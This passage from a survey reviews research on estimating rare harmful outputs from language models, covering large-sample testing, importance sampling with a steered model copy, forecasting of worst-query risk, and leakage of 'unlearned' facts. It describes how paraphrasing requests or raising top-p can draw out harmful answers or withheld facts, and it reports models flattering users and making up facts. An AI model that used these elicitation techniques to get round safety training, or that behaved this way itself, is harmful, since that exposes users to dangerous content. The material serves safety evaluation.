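The last column counts requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so it doesn't mean that 74% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of being counted. For some requests, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples.

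Judge errors matter much more here than in a test with one answer per request. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model always refused. The judge seems to have done better than this, since only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had any flagged answer. If the judge errs equally often on every request, its error rate on Olmo's answers is at most about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, errors would account for flagged answers on no more than 18% of requests to the other models, but the judge may make more mistakes on refusals that those models phrase differently.

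The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, but many systems use a lower one. Lowering it to 0.2 multiplies every difference between logits by five. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 and "Sorry" the other 0.99 at a temperature of 1, this reduces the probability of "Sure" to about one in 10 billion. Exposure estimates therefore need the same sampling settings as the deployed system.

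Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, the technique that corrects for outdated rollouts in reinforcement learning. They shift the internal activations of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this copy, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

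$$\hat{D}(s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(x_i \mid s)}{\mu(x_i \mid s)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $s$ is the request, $\pi$ the original model, $\mu$ the altered copy and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the sampled answers. The judge's verdict $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the copy gives it with probability 0.1. That answer then appears in one sample in ten on average, and each appearance is weighted by $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$, so its average contribution is the correct 0.0001.

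The copy must be able to write every answer that the original can, and its probabilities must stay close to the original's. Otherwise, a few answers with very large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mix some of the original's probabilities into the copy's, and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose these settings using a tenth of the requests.

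With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with plain counts from 10,000 samples. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked for estimating how often models flattered the user or made up facts when answering harmless questions.

The comparison leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 samples would still contain no harmful answers 37% of the time. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

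Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to disguise them, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate went from about one in 8 million to 0.28. New samples for 100 requests supported the estimates. With 100 attempts at each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst paraphrases. An estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts how the model will respond to another. People who try to get around a model's safeguards may raise the probability further.

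### Forecasting from a small test to heavy use

A developer who has measured a few hundred queries still has to predict how the model will behave on many more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is forbidden, the elicitation probability is the disallowed mass computed over whole answers.

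They forecast three quantities for a set of $n$ queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one case if the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. A million queries at 0.00001 each and a million queries of which twenty are at 0.5 and the rest at zero both give ten cases on average, and an aggregate risk close to 1. But the worst-query risk is 0.00001 in the first set and 0.5 in the second, where a developer could remove the whole risk by finding and fixing twenty queries.

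Larger sets of queries are more likely to include an unusually effective one, so the worst-query risk tends to rise with $n$. To forecast the rise, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a simple approximation for many distributions when $n$ is large:

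$$Q(n) \approx c \log n + d$$

They fit the constants $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then that one query in 10,000 has a probability above $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.002, and one in 100,000 has one above $10^{-1.78}$, or about 0.017.

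The main experiments used four Claude models and 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each question. Jones and colleagues used tests with 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The longest forecasts extrapolate to 900 times as many queries as were tested.

The extreme-value forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The extreme-value forecasts came within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so if the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within one order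 of magnitude. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. A model could give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but errors on a logarithmic scale are naturally small when the probabilities are high. The average absolute error in the probability itself was also 0.17, which is substantial.

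Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users may ask different questions than testers do, and the effect of paraphrasing suggests that this difference could matter as much as the number of queries. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst-query risk with good results, using 30% of their paraphrases to predict the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same request.

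### When the best estimator depends on the cost of errors

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that methods for estimating rare events can rank differently depending on how the methods' errors are scored. Parulekar and Liu used transformers with one to four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random inputs. Earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by running each model on about 4 billion inputs for each type of text.

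Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the token often found none and estimated its probability as zero. A method that recombines parts of the network's internal activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities. Its estimates were closer to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

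Common error measures become infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu propose one that stays finite and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Without the correction for zeros, one setting gives the following error for a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$:

$$\frac{q}{p} - \log\frac{q}{p} - 1$$

This measure gives a tenfold underestimate a penalty of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate a penalty of 1.4. On this measure, the method that overestimates did better than Parulekar and Liu's. When the penalties for the two kinds of error were about equal, their method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third.

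These results come from single tokens and tiny models, so they don't show which method is best for full answers from a large model. Estimates of zero are a problem there too, because a zero may mean only that the sampling missed the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues list an estimate of 0.0 for one request to Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for a paraphrase of it. Jones and colleagues also report an average error that weights overestimates and underestimates equally, although an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

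### Withheld facts that repeated sampling finds

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information from a model without harming its other abilities. Researchers know the withheld fact, so checking whether an answer reveals it is easier than judging whether an answer is harmful. They usually ask the model about the fact and check its greedy answer.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Judging by its greedy answers, the model had forgotten them, but some sampled answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%. The true chances may be much lower, since an upper bound also depends on the number of samples. With no correct answers, the 95% bound would be 14% after 20 samples and 0.3% after 1,024.

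They also drew 1,024 answers to a question from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Models with the same greedy score could have very different ranges of sampled answers. For two unlearning methods, the average sampled answer on TOFU revealed about as much as the greedy one, so the greedy test reflected the average accurately but not the variation. Models that refused harmful requests under greedy decoding also gave more harmful answers when sampled.

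Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how leakage grows when someone asks repeatedly. Their score, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers. If every answer either leaks the fact or doesn't, and each leaks with probability $p$, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$. They estimate it by drawing $n = 200$ answers, counting the number $c$ that leak, and computing the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of those:

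$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of the 200 answers leak, the estimate is 0.01 for one attempt, 0.54 for 64 attempts and 0.87 for 128. The table gives average scores on TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 1 without truncation. The retrained model's training data left out the facts that the other models were supposed to forget.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
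|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

NPO's score of 0.745 is only 0.123 above the retrained model's 0.622, so the failure is less severe than it looks from the score alone. The retrained model could not have known facts about invented authors, so it must have guessed some answers correctly, or the automatic scoring accepted some wrong ones. Only the excess over the retrained model's score is evidence that a model kept the facts. NPO removed about half of this excess at 128 samples and about 70% at one sample, while GradDiff removed about a fifth in both cases.

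RULE-GradDiff, developed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, has the opposite problem. It repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the leaked answers to the training data as examples to avoid. The resulting model almost never gives the right answer, even by luck. A model that had never seen the facts would guess correctly more often, so the near-zero score shows that training suppressed those particular answers. Someone who compared the unlearned model with an ordinary one might be able to infer which answers the developers wanted to hide.

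Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty in the table to make answers about forgotten topics less varied. It reduced leakage in their tests, but here NPO leaked slightly more with it than without it. Making answers less varied protects a fact only if the answers that become more likely are wrong.

Top-p truncation can also hide leaks. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with the number of samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. When top-p was 1, leakage grew even at a temperature of 0.2. A withheld fact can therefore reappear if someone raises top-p.

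A correct answer is much better evidence that a model retains a fact if the answer is hard to guess. One question, based on a news article, asks which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model trained without the article produced the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 samples. A number close to 666 is an easy guess. Another question asks for the full name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv, which is harder to guess. In 128 samples, NPO's most revealing answer was the correct "Moshe Ben-David", while the retrained model's was "Amos Golan". BLUR-NPO's was "Yossi Ben-David", which counted as successful unlearning although the surname was right.

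The wording of the question matters for facts too. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that models can learn to suppress answers to particular forms of a question while keeping the knowledge, so a test that uses only those forms overestimates forgetting. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing the internal representations of unlearned and retrained models as well as their outputs, because traces of a fact can remain recoverable from the representations after the answers have changed.

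### A retained tendency or a residue

A small probability on a forbidden answer has two possible explanations. The model may have kept a tendency to give the answer, which a change of wording or settings could bring out. Or the probability may be a residue of softmax, which never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Exposure estimates don't depend on which explanation is right, but predictions about what happens when the queries or settings change do.

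A model is extremely unlikely to produce a long, detailed answer if every token in it has a low probability. If each of 50 necessary tokens had a probability of 0.01, the whole answer would have a probability of $10^{-100}$. A particular answer that appears once in 10,000 samples must therefore depend on a few unlikely tokens, after which the model gives the remaining tokens high probability. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, once the sampler happened to draw "1", the first token of a withheld answer, the model gave much higher probabilities to the next tokens, "3" and "years".

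It therefore helps to split the probability of a harmful answer into two factors:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{starts to comply}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{starts to comply})$$

The probability of an unsafe answer is the probability that the model tries to help, multiplied by the probability that its answer is harmful when it does. Two models can both have a total of 0.0001 for different reasons. The first tries to help with probability 0.0002, and half of those answers are harmful. The second tries to help half the time, but its answers are harmful with probability only 0.0002, perhaps because it lacks the knowledge. A change that weakened refusals would be much more dangerous in the first model. Researchers can estimate how often a model's attempts to help are harmful by starting the answer with a few compliant words and sampling the rest, though the forced opening may itself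 change what follows.

Comparing the model with an earlier version shows how much training lowered the total probability of an unwanted answer. If the earlier version gave a harmful answer 30% of the time and the released model gives one once in 100,000 samples, training reduced the probability by a factor of 30,000. If both versions give one once in 100,000 samples, the low rate is no evidence that safety training worked. A model with the same training in following instructions but none in refusing is a better comparison than a base model, which has learned only to predict text and may continue a request with more questions instead of answering it. For a withheld fact, the best comparison is a model retrained without that fact.

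Researchers can also compare forbidden answers with harmless ones that should be about equally unlikely, such as a bread recipe given in response to a harmful request. If the model gives recipes and harmful instructions equally often, the harmful answers look like general noise, but if it almost never gives recipes, the harmful answers are a specific response to the request. For a withheld fact, researchers should compare the correct answer with similar wrong ones. If an unlearned model gives the correct name a higher probability than 99 equally common names, while a retrained model ranks it near the middle, the unlearned model has probably kept some information about the name.

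The samples should also be coherent. In their tests on harmless questions, Angell and colleagues counted an answer as flattering or made up only if a judge also found it coherent. This excludes garbled text that the other judge flags by mistake. Incoherence can also make unlearning look more successful than it is. On questions about hazardous biology, Reisizadeh and colleagues found no leakage from a model trained with NPO, however often they sampled, because its free-form answers were gibberish. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to the multiple-choice options, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. NPO had damaged the model's ability to answer, so the lack of leaks isn't evidence that it removed only the hazardous knowledge.

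Retraining is another way to check. If a model relearns an answer much faster than a model that never knew it, it has probably kept part of what it needs to produce that answer, as the chess models did.

The harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found seem to come from an ability the models retained and do not always refuse to use, rather than from noise. The answers were useful enough to pass the judge, and simple paraphrases of the requests sometimes made them common. They are not evidence that the models prefer to give harmful answers, since a model that refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 has a strong tendency to refuse it. In the unlearning tests, guessing explains much of the leakage at 128 samples, but the models trained with GradDiff and NPO leaked more than the retrained model, which suggests that these methods left some of the facts in place.
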